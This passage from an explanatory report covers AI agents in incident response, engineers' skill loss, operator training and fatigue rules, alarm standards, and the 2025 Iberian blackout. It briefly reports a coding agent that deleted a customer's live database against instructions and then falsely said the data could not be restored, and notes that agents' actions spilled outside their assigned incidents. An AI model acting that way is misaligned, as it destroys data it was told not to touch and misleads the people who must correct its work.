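| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
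| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

The winner also used fixed rules to group the alerts. As faults accumulated, most agents wrote many more reports but took few additional actions. In one case, Claude Code found the right service, tried two changes that did not help, and had a third rejected. It then chose the correct remedy two minutes before the fault ended, too late for it to work.

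These scores probably understate what agents can do now. Tian and colleagues did not use the strongest models of late 2026, limited each run to less than $8 and deliberately set a heavier load than in a normal hour. They also didn't test a human team, and an engineer woken at night might need most of those 4 to 12 minutes just to log in. The results are better evidence that success on single incidents doesn't carry over to many at once, which is when engineers would most want help.

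*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repair is safe as well as effective. Its 20 tasks use real open-source applications under a steady load, and the agent has to fix the fault while keeping measures of the whole system stable. An attempt takes 68 steps on average, so an engineer who spent 30 seconds reviewing each step would need 34 minutes, which is longer than many outages should last.

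Agents have also caused damage. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make any changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Engineers who supervise such agents need to understand how software fails, and many now learn with AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how using AI affects what engineers learn. The study randomly assigned 52 software engineers, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience, to work with or without an AI assistant. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, an unfamiliar library for writing programs that do several things at once. The assistant used GPT-4o, now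 an old model, and could supply the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find an error in code and explain it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to debug.

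How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 22 minutes and 65%. Four who relied on the assistant to find and fix their errors were the slowest and had the lowest average score, 24%. But the participants chose how to use it, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

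The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure how these engineers would handle an outage a year later. Other evidence is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, and it was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, which fits the pattern among the programmers. An assistant that provides a finished repair may therefore teach an engineer much less than one that explains the fault.

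### Whether engineers still need to take over

If agents become better than engineers at diagnosing faults, a company might reasonably stop paying to keep its engineers in practice. An agent can search far more logs than a person, works all night and doesn't forget a procedure it hasn't used for a year. Some human skills do become useless. Even a perfectly trained engineer would have been too slow for a 30-second failover of Google's database.

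The argument is much weaker for the largest outages, because diagnosis may be only a small part of the work. AWS engineers found the first cause in 50 minutes, about 6% of the whole disruption. Instant diagnosis of that fault would have saved at most those 50 minutes, although an agent might also have handled the later failures faster. At Rogers, diagnosis took more than half the time, so a good agent with access to the logs could have helped a great deal. But an agent that relied on the Rogers core network would have lost access along with the engineers, and one that relied on Facebook's internal tools would have lost them during Facebook's outage.

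A company could run a backup agent on separate equipment with its own network connection. This would be worth doing, and the connection would also help engineers. Someone might still have to work on a router in person, and would need to know enough to notice if the agent's instructions didn't match the equipment.

Someone also has to judge the agent's repairs. In SRE-Marathon, up to 35% of one agent's actions affected parts of the system outside the incident it was working on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. It also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of a program). Every faulty code change in SRE-Marathon had passed its unit tests.

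Software can do some of this judging, for example by checking that errors have stopped and customers can connect again. Companies can therefore let operators lose many routine skills, but it is worth preserving their ability to get into the system when the usual route is down, switch off automation safely, restart services in the right order and recognise a repair that will cause more damage.

### Rollback, staged release and practice outages

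Software engineers can often undo a mistake by returning to the previous version of a program, which they call a rollback. They can also release a new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of servers first, and compare the errors there with those on the other 99%. If the new version fails completely, about 1% of users notice. Pipeline operators cannot undo an oil spill, and a grid company has no spare grid on which to test a new controller with real customers.

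These methods work less well when one part can bring down the rest. At Rogers, the core routers stopped handling traffic 15 minutes after staff changed the first router. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback, which restores a router's old settings if an engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Xona Partners are unsure whether it would have helped. AWS had no new release to reverse, because the flaw was already in its software. Rollback also can't recover deleted data unless the company has kept a copy.

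Companies can put similar limits on automatic actions. After its outage, AWS said it would cap how much equipment one of its systems could remove when health checks failed. A cap like that on Google's disk-erasing program could have saved most of the cluster.

Practice outages prepare engineers for the failures that automation leaves to them. Google cites the loss of practice as a reason for regular drills. In one drill, known as the Wheel of Misfortune, a colleague describes an outage, often a real past one, and an engineer explains what they would check. The colleague replies with what the screens would show, and they continue until the engineer finds a remedy. The drill exercises diagnosis and takes very few resources, but engineers won't learn from it that a password has expired or that a command no longer exists.

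Facebook's "storm" drills can reveal such problems because they take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook credits the drills with giving its engineers the experience to restart everything after the 2021 outage without another major failure. AWS, which had no procedure for recovering its overloaded server-tracking system, needed about three hours to restore it. The two systems are too different to compare fairly, but both cases suggest that companies should practise restarting a service as well as finding the fault.

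Drills prepare people only for the situations they include. Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone. Rogers trained its continuity team every year, but backup connections were missing, and Xona Partners concluded from this that nobody had thoroughly tested the recovery plan. A drill that began with everyone switching off their Rogers phones would have exposed one of the gaps within minutes.

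## Rules on training, fatigue and alarms

Facebook decided for itself how often to practise for outages. Companies that run pipelines, power grids and nuclear reactors have less choice, because the law requires them to train their operators and sometimes limits their operators' working hours. Most of these rules date from before companies used AI in control rooms. They require companies to prepare for equipment failures and computer outages, but few address operators who have relied on a working AI system for years.

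### The study behind the pipeline rule

In several pipeline accidents, the NTSB noticed that SCADA screens had shown signs of a leak well before anyone responded. Its 2005 study, *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, examined 13 accidents from 1992 to 2004, including Bellingham. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident more severe.

A clear example comes from Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996. An alarm indicated that more liquid was entering a pipeline than leaving it, but it appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another. The operator did not read the whole message and misinterpreted it. An hour later the same kind of alarm appeared by itself, and the operator reacted. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter reporting the study's findings to the pipeline regulator, the company later reduced its leak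 alarms from between 150 and 200 a day to about 60.

The NTSB also surveyed control centres. Twenty-six of the 78 that answered a question about alarm reviews had no plan for them, and only 23 of 91 had a simulator. Operators learned mainly on the job, where they might never see a leak. The NTSB recommended a common standard for screen graphics, regular alarm reviews, and leak training on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise. It also called for fatigue data in accident reports and computer-based leak detection on most lines.

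In 2006 Congress told the regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), to put the first three recommendations into law and to make every company limit its operators' hours. Trade associations asked PHMSA to withdraw its first draft as too broad and too costly. In response, the final rule, published in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), required alarm reviews monthly instead of weekly and dropped a requirement to check every existing SCADA reading against the equipment in the field. PHMSA reasoned that staff would already have noticed any serious errors in displays they used every day. That is plausible for a pressure reading that changes constantly, but less so for one that matters only in an emergency.

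### What pipeline companies must do

The rule has two versions, 49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids and 49 CFR 192.631 for gas. The main duties in the liquid version, from eCFR's *Control room management*, are these:

| Subject | What the company must do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Define what operators may decide in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and who can overrule them | Written procedures |
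| Shift change | Record the change and pass on specified information | Every change |
| Alarm faults | Find safety readings that gave false alarms, or that staff had silenced or disconnected for too long | Monthly |
| Alarm limits and workload | Check the limits, and check that operators have time to respond | Yearly |
| Training | Review the content of the programme | Yearly |
| Loss of SCADA | Test any backup system and the communication plan for manual operation | Yearly |

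Several of these duties address mistakes made at Marshall, such as the incomplete handover to the night crew. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), which is guidance, not law, calls for a formal handover even after an uneventful shift. In 2017 PHMSA added team training and the duty to define who can overrule an operator. The training must include people who usually give operators important information, as Enbridge's leak analysts did.

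The rule sets no minimum number of training hours. Companies must teach operators to recognise abnormal conditions, but can use a tabletop exercise instead of a simulator. Separate qualification rules let each company choose how often to retest its operators.

A gas control room that serves fewer than 250,000 connections, or runs a transmission line with no compressor station, has to follow only the requirements on fatigue, inspection and record-keeping. The test applies to each control room separately, so a holding company with several small ones can avoid the alarm and training requirements even if it serves more than 250,000 connections in total.

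### Limits on working hours

Pipeline operators have no numerical limit in federal law. Each company must set its own maximum, which it can exceed only in an emergency, and must schedule enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. For shift workers, PHMSA suggests no more than 14 hours in any 24 and 65 in any seven days. The weekly figure matches five 12-hour shifts with a half-hour handover at each end:

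5 × (12 + 1) = 65 hours

NERC's standards for the North American grid don't limit operators' working hours, and US labour law generally requires extra pay for overtime without capping an adult's hours. The NRC adopted a binding limit for nuclear operators in 2008. In the European Union, the Working Time Directive covers grid operators along with most other workers.

| Operators | Binding number? | Main limits |
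|---|---|---|
| US pipelines | No, each company sets its own | PHMSA suggests 14 hours in 24 and 65 in seven days |
| US power grid | No | None |
| US nuclear plants | Yes | 16 hours in 24, 26 in 48 and 72 in seven days |
| EU power grids | Yes, with exceptions | An average of 48 hours a week and 11 hours' rest a day |

EU countries can relax the daily rest rule for electricity and gas supply if workers get equivalent rest later, and can let individuals opt out of the 48-hour average working week. The nuclear figures may also have changed, because a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months.

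A binding limit can be looser than a suggested one. The NRC's weekly maximum for nuclear workers is higher than the one PHMSA suggests, although the NRC also requires regular days off or a lower average over several weeks. The NRC is stricter on single shifts, allowing 16 hours, not counting handovers, while PHMSA's guidance allows an occasional 18-hour shift, or 19 hours with handovers.

Limits on total hours also don't account for the effect of working at night. The NTSB's letter describes a study at a petrochemical plant in which night workers rated their alertness at 8.1 out of 10 in the second hour of a shift and 5.1 in the tenth. Day workers stayed alert throughout. PHMSA advises extra precautions between 2 and 6 a.m., such as task rotation or a planned nap. The first restart at Marshall began at 4:04 a.m., though the time alone does not show that the crew was tired.

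None of these limits addresses boredom. One commenter on PHMSA's draft wanted the rule to address monotony, and another proposed that operators record an observation every 15 minutes. PHMSA adopted neither idea. Bainbridge had already doubted that written logs keep people attentive. PHMSA acknowledges in its guidance that automation can cause monotony and lapses in vigilance, but the rule does not require companies to measure either.

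### Training and testing on the grid and in nuclear plants

Grid operators in North America must pass a NERC exam before they can work unsupervised in the main control-room roles. The credential lasts three years. Under the programme's long-standing terms, transmission operators renew it by completing 140 hours of approved training in that time, including 30 hours of simulation. Reliability coordinators, who oversee a wider region, need 200 hours.

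A separate NERC standard, PER-005-2 (*Operations Personnel Training*), requires each company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train its operators to do them and review the list every year. The company must verify "at least once" that each operator can perform each assigned task, and has six months to do so when a task is new or has changed. An operator could therefore pass a check in the first year of a career and never have to repeat it if the task stayed the same.

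Companies responsible for limits that protect a whole region must also use simulation in emergency training. The standard doesn't specify how many hours or how often. The previous version required 32 hours of emergency training a year, a figure some training companies still quote. FERC approved the current version and retired the old one in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

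NERC's emergency standards are more specific about black start, which means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside supply:

- Operators receive restoration training every year.
- Reliability coordinators run two restoration drills a year, and must invite each transmission company in their plan to at least one every two years.
- Companies test black-start generators at least every three years.
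- Companies test their backup control-centre arrangements every year, for at least two continuous hours.

EU Regulation 2017/1485 requires grid companies to train and certify their real-time operators. A certificate lasts up to five years, though a company can extend it for operators who keep practising and training. Each company designs its own programme and certifies its own staff, whereas NERC sets a common exam. EU Regulation 2017/2196 requires black-start tests at least every three years.

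US reactor operators face the most frequent tests. They requalify in continuous cycles of up to two years, with an operating test every year and a written exam in each cycle. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 supervised hours on shift before taking charge again.

The NRC's regulations also list what reactor operators should practise, including controlling the feedwater by hand during startup and shutdown. Of all these rules, this list is the closest to Bainbridge's advice on manual practice. If the NRC approves, a plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the operator's job, so the requirement for manual practice depends partly on what that analysis includes in the job.

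### Alarm targets

Two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, cover how companies choose, design and review alarms. They also give targets for one operator's workload, measured over at least 30 days:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1, with 2 as the most an operator can manage |
| Average alarms in a day | About 144, with 288 as the most an operator can manage |
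| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

At Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. If they shared the alarms equally, each had about 125 in 10 minutes, more than 60 times the manageable average. At Gramercy, 150 to 200 leak alarms a day would alone have exceeded one operator's daily target for all alarms. Even 60 leak alarms a day would have used up 42% of that target.

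A control room can meet the daily average target and still have a dangerous flood of alarms. If it received 100 alarms in one day, it would meet the target even if they all came within the same 10 minutes. The 1% limit on time spent in floods is meant to catch this, but it is fairly generous. A 30-day month contains 4,320 ten-minute periods, so an operator could spend 43 of them, or about seven hours, in floods without breaking the limit.

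These targets are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them compulsory. PHMSA encourages pipeline companies to use ISA-18.2 but sets no maximum of its own because, it says, every pipeline is different. A low alarm rate does not prove that an alarm system is good. During the 90 minutes when FirstEnergy's alarm software was frozen, the company would have met every target for the number of alarms.

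### Whether the rules have changed anything

In 2005, a third of the control centres that responded to the NTSB had no plan for reviewing alarms. Every liquid pipeline control room under the rule must now have one, but a written plan does not show that operators recognise leaks sooner. The responses to the leaks off Huntington Beach in 2021 and Louisiana in 2023 were slow, and both came after the team-training deadline.

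Two spills can't prove that the rule failed either. PHMSA's finding that the benefits would exceed the costs was a forecast made before companies had to comply. The improvement at Gramercy is better evidence that reviews can reduce the number of alarms. But that review followed an NTSB recommendation years before the rule existed, and the NTSB did not report in its letter whether operators responded faster afterwards.

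Fatigue rules have a similar problem. In 2000 the agency then responsible for pipelines searched its accident database and concluded that fatigue was not a factor. The NTSB pointed out that the database did not contain operators' work schedules.

Enforcement figures would also be hard to interpret, because a fall in penalties could mean that companies were complying better or that inspectors were doing less. Oil & Gas Watch's *As nearly 4,000 miles of new gas pipelines roll across Texas* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was cutting enforcement of pipeline safety rules. A better measure would be how long it took to shut down the line after the first sign of a leak on the screen, for leaks of similar size before and after companies had to comply in 2012. Researchers would need to include leaks that operators handled well.

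### Do the rules require operators to manage without AI?

The yearly test of manual pipeline operation seems closest to such a requirement. PHMSA expects companies to leave out any equipment that would probably fail along with SCADA, send qualified people to the field and practise the important decisions. An AI assistant that depends on SCADA data would therefore be unavailable during a realistic test.

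But the test covers the company's arrangements, and a company can check a representative sample of them without testing every operator. A company that would shut the pipeline down if SCADA failed needs only procedures for doing so safely and monitoring the line afterwards. The test also covers only a failure of the whole system, not the more awkward case in which the screens still work but the AI has stopped giving advice or is giving bad advice.

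Under PHMSA's guidance, the rule still applies when SCADA can detect a problem and make the pipeline safe by itself, so companies with such systems must still train their operators. However, the provisions on who can overrule an operator were written for people. An AI adviser could gain as much influence as the analyst had at Marshall, and the rule does not require the company to show that operators can recognise when the AI is wrong.

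The rule also has a gap on software changes, because it does not specifically mention retraining a machine-learning controller. It requires companies to consult control-room staff about physical changes to a pipeline, and liquid pipeline companies must also follow an industry standard on managing change.

Automation could even reduce what grid companies have to test. Suppose a company's operators choose how to relieve an overloaded line, and it then installs an AI system that chooses for them. At its next yearly review, the company could replace "choose a remedy" on its task list with "review the recommended remedy". It would then have six months to verify the new skill, but would no longer have to verify the old one. A careful company would keep both tasks on the list, but under PER-005-2 that decision is the company's.

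The nuclear rules come closest to requiring proof that operators can work without an AI aid, because each operator must regularly demonstrate their skills on a simulator. But the rules do not specifically require a test with the aid switched off. Examiners could add one to the existing simulator tests, which would be easier than creating a new testing programme for pipelines or the grid.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Developers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Companies that use the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

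The EU AI Act requires competence in overseeing the AI, but it does not require a test of whether operators can run the grid without it. An operator with a working stop button may therefore not know what to do after pressing it. The Act may also leave out some important controllers, such as a program that decides how to route power, because its definition of a safety component focuses on systems that protect infrastructure or people and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

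Guidance from cybersecurity agencies comes closer to Bainbridge's concern. In December 2025 the US agency CISA and partners in Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and advises companies to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for failures. The advice is sound, but companies do not have to follow it.

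On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of AI in the state's gas, water and electric utilities and ordered the companies to report on their use of it twice a year. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the regulators' concern about new risks to critical infrastructure. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists the uses as facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, so the audit reaches well beyond control rooms. Regular reports could reveal a growing dependence on AI before an accident does, particularly if each company had to state when its operators last did the same work without it.

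## Simulators, drills and manual practice

Operators can practise working without AI either on the live system or on a simulator. Bainbridge first suggested a short period of hands-on control of the live system in every shift. She wrote that if this idea was "laughable", the company had to provide a simulator.

How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the skill being taught. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simple pictures could teach people to recognise some faults from steady readings. Learning to recognise faults that appear as a change over time requires a simulator whose readings move, and learning to react quickly and accurately requires one that closely copies the plant. A trainer can present a rare fault that the trainee has never met, but no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen one, so Bainbridge wanted training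 to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. On a pipeline, for example, operators can compare the volume pumped in with the volume coming out, which can reveal a leak whatever caused it.

### What refresher training preserves

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant, a procedure of at least 13 steps with a time limit of three or four minutes. A week later, most had a half-hour refresher. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another was tested on it once, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. A third did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. The rest had no refresher. In the third week,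 everyone had to start the plant without help.

Each experiment used a different version of the task. The steps came in a fixed order, branched according to a temperature reading, or had to be run at the same time as a second sequence. The table shows the share of possible mistakes that students made in the final test.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Branching | Two sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
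| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The practice group had the lowest figure every time, though its advantage over the skill-test group was statistically significant only in the branching task. The plant's output fell more sharply. With two sequences to run, students who had practised produced about 68% as much purified gas as at the end of training, and those with no refresher produced 9%. In the branching task, even the practice group produced only 28%. These comparisons exaggerate the loss because they set each student's best attempt in training against the first attempt two weeks later.

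The branching task is the closest of the three to an emergency, since the operator has to assess the plant's condition before choosing the next step. Practice preserved little output there, which is discouraging. But the participants were beginners with two hours' training. The practice group also ran the plant four times and the test group only once, so the experiments can't show that practice is better than testing for the same number of attempts. They show only that a refresher helps a week later, while many control-room drills are months apart.

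*What should I do now?* describes a virtual-reality refresher for 24 trainee chemical technicians, who afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. In a separate industrial programme, 45 people practised teamwork on the job over three sessions and were using more of the teamwork skills by the end.

### Surprise

Frank and Kluge's students knew they were about to start the plant, so the tests measured how well they remembered a procedure. But an operator whose controller fails must first notice the failure. In the complacency experiments described earlier, people busy with other tasks missed most of a reliable system's failures. Operators get no practice in noticing failures from a drill that begins by telling them the controller has failed.

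Trainees in a study by Bahner and colleagues checked a computer's diagnoses more thoroughly after seeing it make mistakes, which is a good reason to include hidden failures in training. The failures also have to be uncommon, because trainees who see one in every session may come to expect it. A valve stuck in every session at Halden, so the crews there could have been expecting trouble.

### Manual flying on ordinary flights

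Aviation has tried Bainbridge's other remedy. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights as well as training. Gan and Gan report that three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient at flying by hand, and was poorly placed to find out how often they did it. US rules require an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days, but this does not measure time spent flying by hand.

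The FAA's advice to fly manually more often is sensible, since simulator studies link recent practice with more accurate manual flying. But those studies compared pilots who already flew different amounts, and did not test whether the advice changed anything. A control room that adopts periods of manual operation could avoid this gap in the evidence by recording them from the start.

### Restarting a dead grid

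A web company can take a data centre offline to practise recovery, but a grid company can't black out a city for training. Its operators rehearse a black start on a simulator or around a table, and engineers test the power stations separately. A full rehearsal has five steps:

1. The operator has a black-start unit, often a hydroelectric station, start itself. Most other stations need outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls.
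2. The operator closes breakers one at a time to build a cranking path, the route of lines and transformers that takes power to a larger station. A long line with almost no load on it pushes the voltage up, so the operator may energise short sections or switch in equipment that absorbs reactive power.
3. The stations now form an island, a small grid with its own frequency. One station takes charge of keeping that frequency steady.
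4. The operator reconnects customers in small blocks, because each block slows the generators.
5. The operator synchronises the island with a neighbouring one and joins them.

Step 4 requires some arithmetic. A generator's droop setting determines how far its frequency falls between no load and full load. Before anyone corrects it, the frequency settles lower by:

frequency drop = droop × normal frequency × (size of block ÷ generating capacity running)

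With 5% droop, the frequency of a 50-hertz island with 100 megawatts of generation drops by 0.25 hertz when the operator connects 10 megawatts of load. A 40-megawatt block would lower it by 1 hertz, to about the point at which European grids start cutting customers off automatically. The block may also draw more power than it did before the blackout, because its refrigerators and heaters all switch on together.

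In step 5, the two islands must have nearly the same voltage and frequency, and their waves must line up. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the waves drift apart by 36 degrees a second and are within 10 degrees of each other for only about half a second at a time. A relay usually checks the moment of closing, and the operators must bring the frequencies close enough together.

### The Iberian blackout

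Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and operators had to restart both grids. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the collapse as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Voltages in Spain had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30. Shortly after noon, power oscillated across the grid in two episodes. Operators calmed the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Because the voltage was low during the oscillations, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have time.

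The voltage began climbing at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage further, and more plants disconnected. Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18. A second later, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and the last link to France stopped carrying power at 12:33:24.

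The collapse itself is an argument for better automation. Only 22 seconds passed between the loss at Granada and the loss of synchronism, too little time for even the most practised operator to diagnose the problem and act. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the investigators want automatic switching for the reactors. They also found that the automatic schemes for cutting off customers worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation.

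Operators had more options earlier in the day. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, asked for more thermal power stations to help control the voltage. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up and began only minutes before the collapse. To be ready by 12:32, it would have had to start at about 11:00, half an hour after the first large voltage changes. A generating unit in Andalusia had also become unavailable the evening before. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, says that another unit filled in overnight, but Red Eléctrica concluded in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

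These operators were actively controlling the grid. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor six times in three hours. EPRI points out that programs such as contingency analysis typically run every 5 to 15 minutes, so rapid switching can leave operators with results for a grid that has already changed.

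EPRI also argues that experience with older grids doesn't fully prepare operators for grids with many inverters, and that typical training simulators can't reproduce the new behaviour. An operator could practise on such a simulator every week and never see a voltage collapse like this one. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants in Spain, paid for the review and had an interest in drawing attention to Red Eléctrica's decisions. EPRI does not show that the grid company's operators were poorly trained.

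### What practice could have changed in the restoration

Spain could draw power from France over a line that was live again at 12:44, and from Morocco over a link that was live again at 13:04. Meanwhile, Spanish hydroelectric stations attempted black starts, which means starting without power from the grid. Power Peak Digest reports eight working islands in Spain by 15:30. But black starts failed in several areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones.

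Portugal's only neighbour was Spain, so it depended on two black-start stations. After failed attempts, these started successfully at 16:11 and 17:26 Spanish time (ENTSO-E, 2025), the first more than three and a half hours after the collapse. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) describes how operators reconnected customers near the two stations and then worked outwards. A line from Spain provided support from 18:36. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00.

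Three days after the blackout, ENTSO-E's *Iberian black out* (2025) praised the "high preparedness" of both grid companies. Power Magazine reports that the investigators' later findings were more mixed. Black-start units were hard to start, and solar and wind plants that operators could not control made islands unstable. Telephone systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies. The investigators recommend realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years, in which companies practise reconnecting customers, synchronising islands and deciding who controls the frequency.

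Those recommendations suggest that more practice would have helped, but they don't show how much. A black start can fail because of a faulty part as well as an inexperienced crew. Portugal's prime minister also thought the country had too few suitable stations, and the energy regulator has since told the grid company REN to contract two more. Pedro Amaral Jorge, the head of a renewable energy association, told Lusa (2026) that extra black-start stations make restoration more complex. If each one starts its own island, operators have more islands to synchronise, so adding stations could increase the need for joint drills.

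### A drill in which the AI stops

Everyone notices a blackout, but operators may not notice that an AI system has stopped working properly. Suppose an AI system in a grid control room recommends remedies for overloaded lines, and 36 operators train in 12 crews of three. Each crew spends two hours on a simulator every three months. The company has told them that the AI may fail in some sessions, but not when or how, and in most sessions it works normally. One drill could run like this:

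1. Three lines supply a city. One is out for repair, and the other two each carry 60% of their limit.
2. After 40 minutes of routine work, the trainer cuts off the AI's data without telling the crew. Its panel still reads "no action needed". The SCADA readings remain correct.
3. Ten minutes later, another line disconnects. The last line now carries 120% of its limit, and the simulator will disconnect it in 15 minutes.
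4. The crew has to notice the overload, stop relying on the AI, choose a remedy and carry it out.
5. The trainer ends the drill when the line has stayed within its limit for ten minutes, then replays it with the crew.

In another session, with a different but equally difficult overload, the panel goes blank instead. The trainer times each crew from the moment the line disconnects. These results are invented:

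| Measure | AI working | AI panel blank | AI panel frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until someone correctly explains the problem | 1 min | 3 min | 7 min |
| Actions that worsen the overload or break another limit | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Time until the line is back within its limit for good | 6 min | 10 min | 14 min |

The crew needs four more minutes when the panel is blank, because it must solve the problem without advice. When the panel is frozen, the crew needs another four minutes, because it trusts the display at first. This crew has only a minute to spare and would benefit from practice in checking the AI as well as in choosing remedies.

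To detect a loss of skill, the company should compare the same crew's results without AI from year to year. Being slower without the AI than with it does not prove that a crew has lost skill, because the AI is expected to save time. The company should also be careful when drawing conclusions from a small number of crews. If 9 of the 12 crews meet the 15-minute deadline, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

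### What practice costs

The drill takes little staff time. Four two-hour sessions a year for 36 operators add up to 288 hours, and one trainer for each session adds 96. The total of 384 hours is about a fifth of one full-time job, although the company also has to cover shifts and write the scenarios.

Manual spells on the live system take no extra hours but carry a risk. Suppose operators run a process by hand for 30 minutes of each 12-hour shift, and make five times as many errors as the controller would:

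errors compared with full automation = 1 + (0.5 ÷ 12) × (5 − 1) ≈ 1.17

The company would have 17% more errors in normal operation. It could schedule live practice for quiet hours and have the controller take over again near a limit, but operators would then practise only the easy part of the job. Live practice suits a slow process, such as the distillation column at ENEOS, but would be reckless for a voltage controller that has to act within seconds.

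Crews can also get better at the drills without getting better at the job. After one drill with a frozen panel, they may learn to check only the time on the AI's display, and they will probably warn their colleagues. A crew that knows it is being timed may act before it understands the problem, so the trainer also counts wrong actions. Some sessions should include advice that looks odd but is correct, so that operators don't learn to overrule the AI every time.

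### AI-written scenarios and tests of human checking

AI could do the work of varying the drills. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) proposes a digital twin of the grid that includes a training simulator for operators and can generate synthetic scenarios. The scenarios are meant for training AI models, but a company could also use them to train operators. An AI program could combine different weather, repairs and equipment failures, and the simulator could reject physically impossible cases. The program could also search for situations where the company's own AI assistant gives bad advice, which would make better drills than random faults.

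The program could use only behaviour that the simulator can calculate, so the weakness EPRI describes would remain. If the same AI model wrote the drills and advised the operators, the drills might also leave out situations that the model gets wrong. An experienced trainer, or a different model, should therefore choose some of the scenarios.

Gan and Gan's 2026 proposal would give such drills a target. A company would name an error that its staff must be able to catch, work out what evidence they would still have without the AI, and test how often they detect the error. Repeated tests would show how quickly the ability fades and whether training restores it. Hours of attendance would not count as proof that staff have the ability. Gan and Gan also cite a 2026 protocol by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues that counts the loss of tacit knowledge against automating a job and can lead to a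 recommendation to keep the job for people.

The tests could also tell a company how cautious its staff should be while the AI is unavailable. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers who have lost practice catch 21.5% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound work. The formula for sensitivity used earlier for vigilance gives:

d′ = z(0.215) − z(0.05) ≈ −0.789 + 1.645 = 0.856

If these reviewers become more suspicious and reject 20% of sound work, their sensitivity stays the same but they catch more errors:

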